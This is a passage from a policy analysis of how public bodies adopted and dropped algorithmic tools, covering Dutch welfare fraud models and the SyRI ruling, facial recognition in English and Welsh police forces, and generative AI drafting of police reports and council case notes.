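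Four days after publication, FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) wrote to the city council, calling for a halt to the profiling until it was clear whether it could be lawful. The city suspended the model in the middle of the year. It later told journalists that it had changed the selection of variables four times and that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove. Yet the city confirmed that it had never used a script in its code for checking whether the model over-selected particular groups. Staff may have checked for bias in some other way.

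The fullest evidence came two years after the audit. According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), journalists had sent more than 100 information requests to public bodies in a dozen countries and chose Rotterdam because of the access it gave them, not because its model was unusual. The city gave them the model and its code. It refused to release the training data but accidentally included them in the source code of some charts.

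The journalists copied the records, changed one characteristic in every copy and ran the model again. When they gave everyone poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when everyone spoke it well. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged, with everything else equal. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as one of a single Dutch man. The journalists did not know which people in the data had broken the rules, so they could not tell how far differences in risk might justify the differences in scores.

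Age affected the scores in Rotterdam's model nearly three times as much as any other variable, and younger people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. Rotterdam was therefore ranking its youngest claimants based on a few dozen earlier cases, many of which staff had not chosen at random.

The city's internal evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If that applied to the 1,000 people investigated each year, the yield would have been as follows:

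| Per 1,000 investigations | Chosen at random | Chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | 210 | 315 |
| No rule broken | 790 | 685 |

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the accuracy results for the journalists, called them "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the model really found 105 more cases per 1,000. But more than two-thirds of the people it selected would still have been investigated for nothing, and the city had accepted the risk of bias for a fairly small gain.

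Rotterdam's council approved the first version of the city's rules for using algorithms in 2022, and Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) proposed a revision that took account of the audit office's advice and the European Union's AI Act. A second audit, requested by the council, was much milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

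Amsterdam set out to avoid these problems. Its Smart Check was meant to select new social assistance applications for closer review, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* covers the project from design to end.

The model used 15 pieces of information, none of them sex, nationality or ethnic background, and a type of algorithm whose workings staff could follow. The city trained it on past investigations. This was a problem from the start, because more than half of the applications in the training data had been labelled worthy of investigation, while staff normally picked out about 7%. The city also admitted that the labels depended partly on the judgement of whoever assigned them.

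Amsterdam then did something that few public bodies have done before using such a tool. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results for the original model were these:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
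| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city judged fairness by the third row because it wanted the harm of needless investigations to be spread evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be investigated needlessly, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The staff whom the model would replace were also biased, but they wrongly investigated women more often than men and, apparently, non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

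To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases where non-Western applicants had deserved investigation and more to cases where they had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. Afterwards, the two groups were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the gap between parents and non-parents widened, and so did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong.

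Some of this is unavoidable. Dividing the third row by the fourth shows that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had cut the share of non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to the Dutch level of 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch. As long as the share needing no investigation differs between the groups, a model that wrongly flags people cannot be equal on both measures, so someone has to choose between them. The 53% and 40% figures may themselves be biased, because they depend on officials' judgements of who deserved investigation.

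In the summer of 2023 the city tried the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and the chance that an investigation was justified hardly changed. A higher threshold would probably have fixed the excess of flags but would not have explained the reversed bias. A few months of applications is a small sample, so chance may account for part of the reversal.

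Amsterdam announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the project. The city had paid for the kind of test that most buyers skip, and the results led it to drop the tool before it became part of daily work. The journalists' figures have some limits because the city ran the analyses itself for privacy reasons and could not exactly reproduce its earlier results.

### The SyRI judgment

SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, was a national system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. Municipalities and national agencies could jointly ask the minister for social affairs to link their records on residents. The software gave points for suspicious combinations in these records, with more points for less likely combinations, and reported anyone above a set threshold. The government used SyRI only in what it called problem neighbourhoods, and had run five projects since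 the law authorising it took effect in 2014.

Several civil rights groups sued the state, and FNV joined them. On 5 February, The Hague District Court (2020) struck down the SyRI legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud could justify interfering with privacy. They held that the state did not have to prove beforehand that SyRI was effective, so the ruling did not depend on whether it worked.

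The law did not protect people enough against misuse. The government kept the risk model, its indicators and the data used in each project secret, and did not have to tell people that it had scored them. The state argued that its inspectorate had validated the model, but the judges said that neither the law nor the proceedings gave them any insight into that validation. They therefore could not tell whether the model linked people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background, and people it had reported could hardly defend themselves. The judges also objected that no independent body reviewed a project before it began.

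The judgment did not apply to municipal tools. The judges held that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves, and distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which officials had exchanged limited data and used objective criteria. They struck down only the provisions on SyRI and left in force section 64 of the same law, which lets public bodies share data to fight fraud. Under that section, Utrecht and several national agencies continued a joint enforcement project in the Overvecht neighbourhood until March 2022, according to Gemeente Utrecht's *Verdiepend onderzoek naar LSI-Overvecht* (2022).

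The judges' reasoning could have been used against some municipal tools. The scorecard's points were not based on objective criteria, and TNO could hardly check how Totta's algorithm worked. But a claimant would have had to bring a separate case. The judges expressly left open whether systems like the scorecard broke European data protection law, although the Dutch technology magazine Computable later reported that they had ruled that such systems did.

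### What made municipalities stop

| Tool | Known users | Event shortly before it ended | Users afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scorecard | 158 municipalities at some time since 2004 | Childcare benefits scandal and SyRI judgment | 5, through the DPS-Matrix |
| DPS-Matrix | 5 municipalities | Journalists' questions, June 2022 | None known |
| Totta's model | Nissewaard and several others | TNO's evaluation, 2021 | Nissewaard stopped |
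| Rotterdam's model | 1 | City audit, April 2021 | None |
| Smart Check | 1, as a pilot | The city's own pilot, 2023 | None |
| SyRI | 5 projects under the 2014 law | Court judgment, February 2020 | None |

The largest fall was in the use of the scorecard in 2020, though the drop from 158 to five exaggerates it, because some municipalities had presumably given it up earlier. The childcare scandal and the SyRI judgment came too close together to separate their effects by date. The emails are the most direct evidence of officials' thinking, and they point to the scandal. The judgment probably gave VNG a legal argument that the scandal made officials willing to listen to.

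The judgment alone led few of the other users to stop using their models. Nissewaard kept its model for another 17 months, Rotterdam for more than a year, and the five municipalities near Utrecht for well over two years. In July 2019, Rotterdam's council had debated the use of SyRI in two of the city's neighbourhoods, while the city's own model continued to rank claimants across the whole city.

Rotterdam, Nissewaard and Amsterdam each dropped its model after someone examined it. These examinations seem to have had little effect elsewhere. In February 2022, four municipalities planned to keep the DPS-Matrix, although the national press had already covered both the Rotterdam audit and Nissewaard's decision. They may have thought that a simple spreadsheet had little in common with machine learning, although it scored some of the same traits.

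Journalists' questions led those last users to stop within weeks. Press attention could not have caused Rotterdam's decision to suspend its model, because the detailed findings on that model appeared nearly two years later. Those findings did not deter Amsterdam, which began its pilot only months after they appeared, though they may have made the city quicker to stop.

There was never a reliable national count of municipalities that scored claimants, although members of parliament had asked for one as early as April 2018 (Tweede Kamer, 2018). In February 2021, NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021) reported a count by the broadcaster NOS that covered all kinds of profiling. It named four municipalities that scored people on social assistance: Nissewaard, Brielle, Deventer and Goirle. Rotterdam and the five DPS-Matrix users were also doing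 so, for a total of at least ten. At least seven of these had stopped by July 2022.

The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, did not ask the five municipalities to explain their use of the scorecard until 2023, after FNV had complained and about a year after they had stopped using it. Its *Sectorbeeld overheid* (2024) described a wider pattern in which ministries drafted laws to authorise data processing that was already under way.

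In June 2022 a member of parliament asked the national government to forbid municipalities from using predictive algorithms until someone had tested them. The junior interior minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, replied that September and pointed instead to existing law and to the AI Act, which was still in preparation (Tweede Kamer, 2022). She added that the cabinet did not supervise municipalities' compliance with privacy law, and that this supervision was mainly the job of each municipality's own data protection officer.

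The national algorithm register, a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use, opened in December 2022. By then the scorecard and the Nissewaard and Rotterdam models were no longer in use. The register could still help warn other municipalities about Smart Check, but its entry for the tool, *Researchworthiness*, does this badly. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but gives no results from the pilot. It still includes the city's earlier claims that the model treated most groups more equally than staff did and was better at judging which applications to investigate.

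## Facial recognition in the police forces of England and Wales

Police forces in England and Wales use facial recognition to search stored photographs and to scan live crowds. All 43 territorial forces can search photographs through one national system, which the Home Office (the interior ministry) bought for them. Live scanning has instead spread from force to force, much as fraud models did among Dutch municipalities. At least 13 forces had used it by March 2026, and more have started since.

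### Two uses and one threshold

Investigators can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a shop camera or a doorbell, with about 19 million police custody photographs. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and lists the closest matches. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, and an investigating officer looks for other evidence before acting. The Police National Database has had this function since 2013, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test, and police now run about 25,000 searches a month.

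For live scanning, officers park a marked van with cameras in a busy street and load a watchlist made for that deployment, such as a list of people wanted by the courts. If a passer-by resembles someone on the list, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop them. The system automatically deletes every face that matches nobody on the list, according to Avon and Somerset Police (2026).

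Both uses depend on a threshold, the score above which the software treats two faces as a possible match. The National Physical Laboratory, the government's measurement institute, tested the national search software at five thresholds for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It searched for photographs of 401 volunteers among about 180,000 custody images. Suppose police run 2,000 searches at the rates it found, half for people in the database and half for people who are not.

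| Threshold | People in the database: found | People in the database: missed | People not in the database: searches that return someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 71 more people and produces 27 wrong results. Lowering it again to 0.70 finds only eight more people and produces another 299 wrong results. Results from real searches will be worse at any threshold, because the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear and the real database is about a hundred times larger. A larger database gives a stranger's face many more chances to match.

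Almost nobody who passes a live facial recognition camera is on the watchlist. Over 52 deployments, Essex Police scanned 1,745,282 faces and recorded 203 correct alerts and one false one. If one face in 1,000 had set off a false alert, there would have been about 1,745 false alerts. Police therefore set a high threshold for a match and accept that they will miss some people on the list. Officers can usually check an alert within minutes by asking who someone is, so false alerts are far easier to notice than the errors of a fraud score, but nobody notices when the system misses someone on the watchlist.

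### The Bridges judgment

The Metropolitan Police first scanned a crowd at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016, and South Wales Police began the following year. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took the Welsh force to court, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that its live scanning had been unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force had also never checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. This breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups.

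The judges held that the force should have taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, and that having an officer check each alert was not enough to meet the duty. They did not find that it was biased. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, which made checking for bias difficult but did not excuse the force.

South Wales Police suspended live scanning after the judgment. The Metropolitan Police had stopped a few months earlier because of the pandemic and resumed in 2022. That year the National Physical Laboratory tested NeoFace, the product from the Japanese company NEC that both forces used. The results, published in 2023, showed no significant difference in false alerts between demographic groups at a threshold of 0.6 or above. At lower thresholds, false alerts were more common for Black people. The judgment thus contributed to a proper test, which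 gave both forces a usable minimum threshold.

The Bridges judgment had less effect on everyone else. It did not ban live scanning, and the search tool in the national database kept running. The Home Office upgraded that tool in 2021, the year after the judgment. Its own tests in 2022 found seven times as many correct matches as before, but more false matches for women than for men and uneven results across ethnic groups, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The government later opened its case for a new law with Bridges, in *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*.

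### From two forces to more than a dozen

Until 2024, live facial recognition was mostly used by police in London and South Wales. The dates below come mainly from Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, and 5 Essex's *The Data Brief*.

| Date | Step |
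|---|---|
| 2024 | Essex Police start, with software from another supplier |
| August 2025 | The Home Office announces ten vans for seven forces |
| January 2026 | The government plans to raise the number of vans from 10 to 50 |
| March 2026 | At least 13 forces have used live scanning |
| November 2026 | Police scan a crowd in Norwich for the first time, and Avon and Somerset Police prepare to start in Bath |

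The count of 13 is approximate. It includes Leicestershire, although Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reported in the same month that Leicestershire had never used live scanning.

The vans removed most of the cost for the forces that received them, including Greater Manchester, Bedfordshire and West Yorkshire. West Yorkshire Police first used one in Leeds on 11 November 2025, according to a caption in the Morning Star's *Tests reveals racial bias in police facial recognition technology*. Other forces borrowed equipment, including Avon and Somerset, which arranged to use South Wales Police's equipment and expertise for its first deployment, planned for 25 November 2026. Avon and Somerset's operational lead described live scanning as "proven technology".

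This is a sensible way to borrow, because the borrowing force gets experienced staff along with the cameras. It avoids what Dolowitz and Marsh call an incomplete transfer. But one day with borrowed equipment cannot show whether scanning works in Bath. Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026) noted that the cameras in Norwich scanned more than 7,000 faces and found no matches. At Essex's rate of one correct alert for every 8,600 faces, a deployment of that size would produce no correct alerts about four times in ten, so the result is weak evidence either way.

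The main evidence that live scanning is useful is the number of arrests. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) cites 962 arrests in London in a year. In Essex there were 69, or about one for every 25,000 faces scanned. Nobody knows how many of these people police would have caught anyway. Ministers also point to Croydon, in south London, where recorded crime during a trial of fixed cameras was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. Before-and-after comparisons like this one made PredPol look effective.

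### Essex and Kent

Essex Police chose software from the Israeli company Corsight. Four years after Bridges, the force said in its equality assessment that it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above, the level at which false alerts were even across groups. Computer Weekly reported that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had found that this figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's product, which Essex did not use. Each product has its own scale of scores, so that test did not show whether Corsight's false alerts would be even at 0.6. When Essex used the software, it set the threshold at 0.55.

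Essex Police then paid for proper tests. Researchers at the University of Cambridge sent 188 actors past the force's vans in Chelmsford, and the laboratory tested the same software separately.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Essex's vans in an Essex street | Footage recorded in 2022 for the London and South Wales tests |
| People on the watchlist whom the software found | 50.7% | 89% |
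| Differences between ethnic groups in who was found | Black participants significantly more likely | Not statistically significant |

Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) explains that the laboratory reused the old footage so that it could compare products fairly. That is a good reason, but a force also needs to know how the software performs with its own cameras, and the local result was much worse. If Cambridge's figure held throughout, the software missed about 200 people on Essex's watchlists who walked past the cameras, roughly as many as it found.

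By the laboratory's figures, Essex should also have had 20 or 30 false alerts in 1.7 million faces, but the force recorded only one. Faces may have scored lower on Essex's cameras, which would have reduced both false and correct alerts. Or officers may not have recorded every false alert.

Only six people set off false alerts in the Cambridge study, but four of them were Black, while Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If errors fell at random, at least four of the six would be Black about one time in 27. The researchers were more concerned that Black offenders are more likely to be caught than other offenders.

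Essex's last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the data protection regulator published an audit of the force. By then, West Yorkshire and other forces had started deployments. According to Big Brother Watch (2026), Essex had scanned 2.5 million faces before it stopped. Essex said it had worked with the supplier and revised its procedures, and was ready to begin again.

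Neighbouring Kent went ahead three months later. Kent Police's *Equality impact assessment* (2026), dated June, proposed adopting Essex's "model, policy, procedure, testing evidence" and supplier. The two forces share the officer who authorises deployments, so this was closer to a joint purchase than to one force copying an unrelated one. Even so, Kent copied much of the paperwork. In the record of consultation, most entries for Kent's own ethics committees and advisers read "TBC", followed by the feedback that Essex had received. Kent also promised to review the threshold after the Cambridge and laboratory tests, which had already come out in March.

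Kent Police said it relied on its neighbour because there was no agreed national standard for live facial recognition and, until very recently, no approved national test. This was a fair reason, since each force had to find what evidence it could.

### The test of the national search tool

The Home Office commissioned the test of the database software, made by the German company Cognitec, in the winter of 2023. It published the results on 4 December 2025. The laboratory reported the following rates for photographs of different groups:

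| Person in the photograph | Not in the database, but the software returned someone (threshold 0.80) | In the database and found (threshold 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |

Overall, the rate of false results was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women comes from photographs of only 60 volunteers and could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, but even 5% would be many times the rate for white women.

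The risk from a false result falls on someone whose custody picture is in the database and who comes up as a possible suspect, not on the person in the photograph. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnic group. The laboratory worked out who would be wrongly listed if police searched for each group in proportion to national arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up about 1% of the people searched for and 9% of those wrongly listed first, while White men would make up 69% and 29%.

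A threshold of 0.90 removes all the false results, but it also misses more people, and more Black men than any other group. Police chiefs had already tried a higher setting.

### A threshold raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned in September 2024, more than a year before publication, that Home Office tests had found the tool biased against women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its order the following month. Wilding and Boffey, who obtained the council's documents, report that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500.

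The forces had reason to complain, since a high threshold probably lost many correct matches. Blurred pictures from street cameras score lower than the volunteers' clear ones. But the drop doesn't show how many of the lost results were correct, because a wrong name at the top of a list is also a lead until someone rules it out. The council could have taken a few hundred solved cases, where police already knew who was pictured, and counted how many of the right people the higher threshold missed. Neither it nor the Home Office appears to have published such a count.

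They also refused to tell journalists what threshold police now use. The Home Office said that, at the threshold police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the false results for Black and Asian people appear.

No outside body could object in time. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy information commissioner Emily Keaney said the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office. Two elected police commissioners, speaking for their national association, the APCC, concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

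The Home Office responded by reissuing training and guidance and relying on officers to check each match, the kind of safeguard that the Court of Appeal had found insufficient by itself. It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate and bought a replacement algorithm, which forces will be able to use from 2027. By then the biased one will have stayed in use for more than two years after the warning. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. But a few months later journalists found that police had arrested a man for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after face-search software confused him with someone else of South Asian heritage.

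### What the regulator checked

Computer Weekly reported that the ICO gave South Wales Police and neighbouring Gwent Police a high level of assurance in August 2025, after auditing how they handled personal data on a scope it had agreed with them beforehand. ICO (2025) warned that this did not amount to approval for other forces. By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that compliance was inconsistent, and worse for stored-image searches than for live scanning.

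These audits mainly examine records, training and governance. Essex received a reasonable level of assurance for its live scanning while the cameras were off because of possible bias. The audit did reveal the pause. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO called on every force to test routinely for bias, though only as advice. Keaney said in August that a growing number of forces were starting live scanning with no experience of using it in public places.

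### One purchase for every force

Ministers, by contrast, described forces as "radically under-utilising" technology and data in their police reform white paper of January 2026, and wrote that adoption "varies markedly across forces" (both quoted in UK Parliament's *Technology in policing*). They propose a National Police Service that would buy technology for all forces, which they expect to be cheaper and quicker.

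The argument for central buying is that a single buyer can afford a good test and require suppliers to take it. No force would then have to cite another product's results, as Essex did, or fill in its assessment with a neighbour's consultation. Officials have shown that this can work, and another Home Office *Summary* (2025) describes how they had the laboratory test an algorithm from the French company Idemia before using it in a planned national face-matching service.

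The existing database tool shows the risk of buying centrally, because a single purchase gave all 43 forces the same flaw at once. In 2025 the Home Office was still running a version released in 2020, although Cognitec had updated the product several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. By contrast, when Essex Police found a fault in its software, it could switch off its cameras without involving other forces.

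If each product had a one-in-five chance of a serious hidden fault and 43 forces chose independently, about nine forces on average would end up with a faulty one. If a national body chose one product for all of them without a better test, the average would still be about nine, but there would be a one-in-five chance that every force had the fault, and otherwise none would. Central buying is therefore an improvement only if the national test lowers the one-in-five chance. Separate buying protects forces less than this example suggests, because they share suppliers and copy one another's evidence.

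A good test is not enough if the buyer can ignore the findings. The laboratory's work on the database tool was independent, thorough and paid for once on behalf of everyone, but the police chiefs disregarded what it found within a month because the forces using the tool wanted more results. A national service whose success ministers measure by speed of adoption would face the same pressure.

The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology in November 2026. The committee asks how national direction should leave room for local needs, and what police should learn from earlier national purchases. It notes that an attempt to modernise the Police National Database was abandoned. Written evidence is due by 3 February 2027.

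The government has also promised legislation. It consulted from December 2025 to February 2026, and announced the expansion to 50 vans almost three weeks before the consultation closed. Liberty (2026), the civil liberties group, welcomed the commitment to a dedicated law in May's King's Speech, but said that safeguards should have come before the cameras. Under the plan in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, police could use only technology that has passed rigorous independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The same announcement mentions £11 million to triple the number of vans.

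Such a rule could have kept the higher threshold in place in 2024, if the watchdog had known about the test and been willing to act against every force at once. It might not catch a tool that treats groups evenly but misses half the people it is meant to find. On 17 November, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would decide whether a technology works, how national standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The Police Reform Bill was expected to contain the answers but had not yet gone before Parliament.

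## Generative AI for police reports and social work notes

In April 2024 Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, launched Draft One, software that writes first drafts of police reports from the cameras' recordings. Researchers began a randomised trial the next month, and by September they had reported that Draft One saved officers no measurable time. PredPol, by contrast, had been on sale for almost a decade before outsiders tested its crime forecasts. Despite the early result, American police departments adopted AI drafting, and British forces and councils used similar tools for witness statements and case notes.

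### From recording to signed record

After an incident, an officer using Draft One enters the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest. Software transcribes the body camera audio, and a language model, originally OpenAI's GPT-4, turns the transcript into a narrative with a fixed structure: the background, the officer's actions, the suspect's reactions and the grounds for suspicion. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) lists the safeguards that Axon described. The officer has to fill gaps in the draft, and Axon may plant mistakes in it to check that the officer reads it. The officer then edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and signs it. A council's note-taking tool works in much the same way, but turns a recording of a home visit or meeting into a case note.

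The transcription software may mishear a word, and the model may leave out a detail or invent one. The transcript also omits anything an officer saw but did not say aloud, so officers in the trial learned to describe events for the microphone. According to the ACLU, customers have reported that Draft One does worse with long interviews, chases, traffic accidents and interruptions from radio chatter.

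These mistakes are hard to find once the officer has signed. EFF found that officers using Draft One paste the text into their own report, and the draft disappears when they close the window. Suppose the software makes a serious mistake in five of every 100 drafts and officers correct four of those five. An auditor who compares the signed reports with the recordings will find one mistake, but can't tell whether the software made few mistakes or the officers corrected most of them. If the officers later stop checking, all five mistakes will get through even though the software has not changed. An auditor who also had the first drafts could measure how often the software makes mistakes and how often officers correct them.

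If a council deletes the audio of a home visit once the social worker has approved the note, the note can only be checked against the memories of the people who were there. Similarly, Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that police reports are often the only official record of an incident, and that they affect pretrial detention and plea bargains.

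### The time-saving claim

Axon's publicity quoted police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who said that Draft One had cut the time they spent writing reports by 82%. That figure came from officers' own estimates, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*

Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, tested the claim in Manchester, New Hampshire, with colleagues including Matthew Barter, a lieutenant in the city's police. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. The officers submitted 755 reports, and the department's records system logged when they opened and finished each one.

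| Reports included | Average time without the tool | Estimated change with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | 30 minutes less | 107 less to 48 more |
| Without the longest 5% | 47 minutes | 3 minutes more | 4 less to 10 more |
| Under one hour only | 30 minutes | No real change | 3 less to 4 more |

*The intervals follow from the published standard errors.*

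The first row is almost uninformative because some reports stayed open for many hours, so the times varied about ten times as much as the researchers had assumed when they calculated the sample size. The second row is more useful because it makes a saving of more than four minutes, or about 9%, unlikely. Leaving out the longest reports could bias the comparison if the tool affected which reports took longest, but the researchers also found no significant effect in a full year of data covering 6,084 reports.

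The timing covered the whole report, including the separate entries officers make for each person they spoke to and each item of property. Draft One may therefore have sped up the narrative without much reducing the total time. A department that wants officers back on patrol sooner needs to reduce that total.

Most officers still believed that Draft One had sped up their writing, according to Techdirt. The Fort Collins figure was based on the same kind of impression. Manchester, the first department to test Draft One, dropped it in 2024.

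Police in Anchorage, Alaska, ran a simpler test, using Draft One free for 90 days until late November 2024. *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (Early, 2024) reported that deputy chief Gina Burington afterwards told a city assembly committee that the department had hoped for significant time savings but "did not find that to be the case". Officers spent the time they had gained checking the drafts and adding what they had seen but not said aloud. Burington's account included no timings or comparison group, so it would be weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the Manchester trial and suggests why the tool saved so little time.

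### Whether the reports are better

A department might still want the software if it improved the reports. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a test by the developers of one drafting system, in which experts rated 113 pairs of reports without knowing which ones officers had written with the system's help. The assisted reports scored 4.20 for terminology, compared with 3.97 for the unassisted reports, and differed little on most other measures. Adams and colleagues report that Axon's internal study of Draft One had similar results.

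A later independent study by Adams et al. was less favourable. In it, 92 senior police officers rated 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers had been approving reports for 22 years on average, yet they were no better than chance at identifying which ones involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate, enough to move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile.

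The result on accuracy is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared six ratings, and if these were independent, at least one would reach the same level of significance by chance about one time in five. All six favoured the reports written without AI, but reviewers who dislike a report tend to mark it down on everything. The reviewers in this study also judged how accurate a report seemed, rather than counting its errors against the recording.

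More worryingly, reviewers approved about 22% of both kinds of report, even though they rated the AI-assisted ones less complete, as one would expect from a tool that works only from a transcript. A supervisor's approval is therefore a weak check for departments that rely on it to catch what the software missed. Language models have improved a great deal since Draft One's launch, so the current version may write more accurate reports than these tests suggest, though even a much better model can't include what the microphone didn't pick up.

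### Why American departments kept adopting

The Manchester trial did not end the spread of AI report-writing tools, though one modest public test can end an information cascade. The Associated Press (2024) reported that police in Oklahoma City were already using Draft One in August 2024. By September 2026, officers in small New Jersey towns such as Mount Holly and Eastampton were drafting reports with AI, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). Rival products had also appeared, including ReportAI from the police software company Mark43. Another, Truleo, turns an officer's voicemail into a report, according to *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025).

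Draft One spread partly because Axon already supplied many departments with cameras, so it was an addition to equipment they had. Some departments could also try it free. Many departments are also small. About three-quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, and most have nobody who can evaluate AI. Small departments would also struggle to repeat the Manchester trial, whose designers calculated that they needed about 700 reports to detect a ten-minute saving. If its officers wrote reports at the same rate as Manchester's, a department with 20 officers would need almost four times as long to collect that many.

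The federal government did little to publicise the result. In January 2025, four months after the Manchester paper, the Justice Department's community policing office published an article on software that could "generate fully detailed reports in minutes" (COPS Office (2025)). By May 2026 the office was funding a podcast, RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), in which researchers discussed whether the software saves time.

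In September 2024 the prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, said it would not accept police reports drafted with AI. Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers* quotes the office's chief deputy, who wrote of "legitimate concerns about some of the products on the market now". Prosecutors can stop police from using a tool without any new law, since police have little use for a report that prosecutors will reject, but each office can do this only in its own area.

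California chose disclosure instead. By 2026 its law, SB 524, required a label on every page of an AI-generated police report, according to Fluent Nonsense's *The Paperwork Revolution*. Departments must also keep the first draft, which might otherwise disappear, so a defence lawyer can ask what the officer changed. These requirements make errors easier to find, but they don't oblige departments to test the software, so they don't directly slow adoption.

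Some New Jersey police departments are waiting for rules and for proof that the tools work, but their officers might still use a free chatbot on their own phones. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, found no statewide rule for police on such use. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, updated in June 2026, does not mention generative AI.

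### Case notes in British councils

Fenning reviewed 101 published cases and found little robust evidence for the AI tools that councils use. The cases are examples, so they cannot show how many councils use note-taking tools or how many use them for social work. Only some include a measure of impact.

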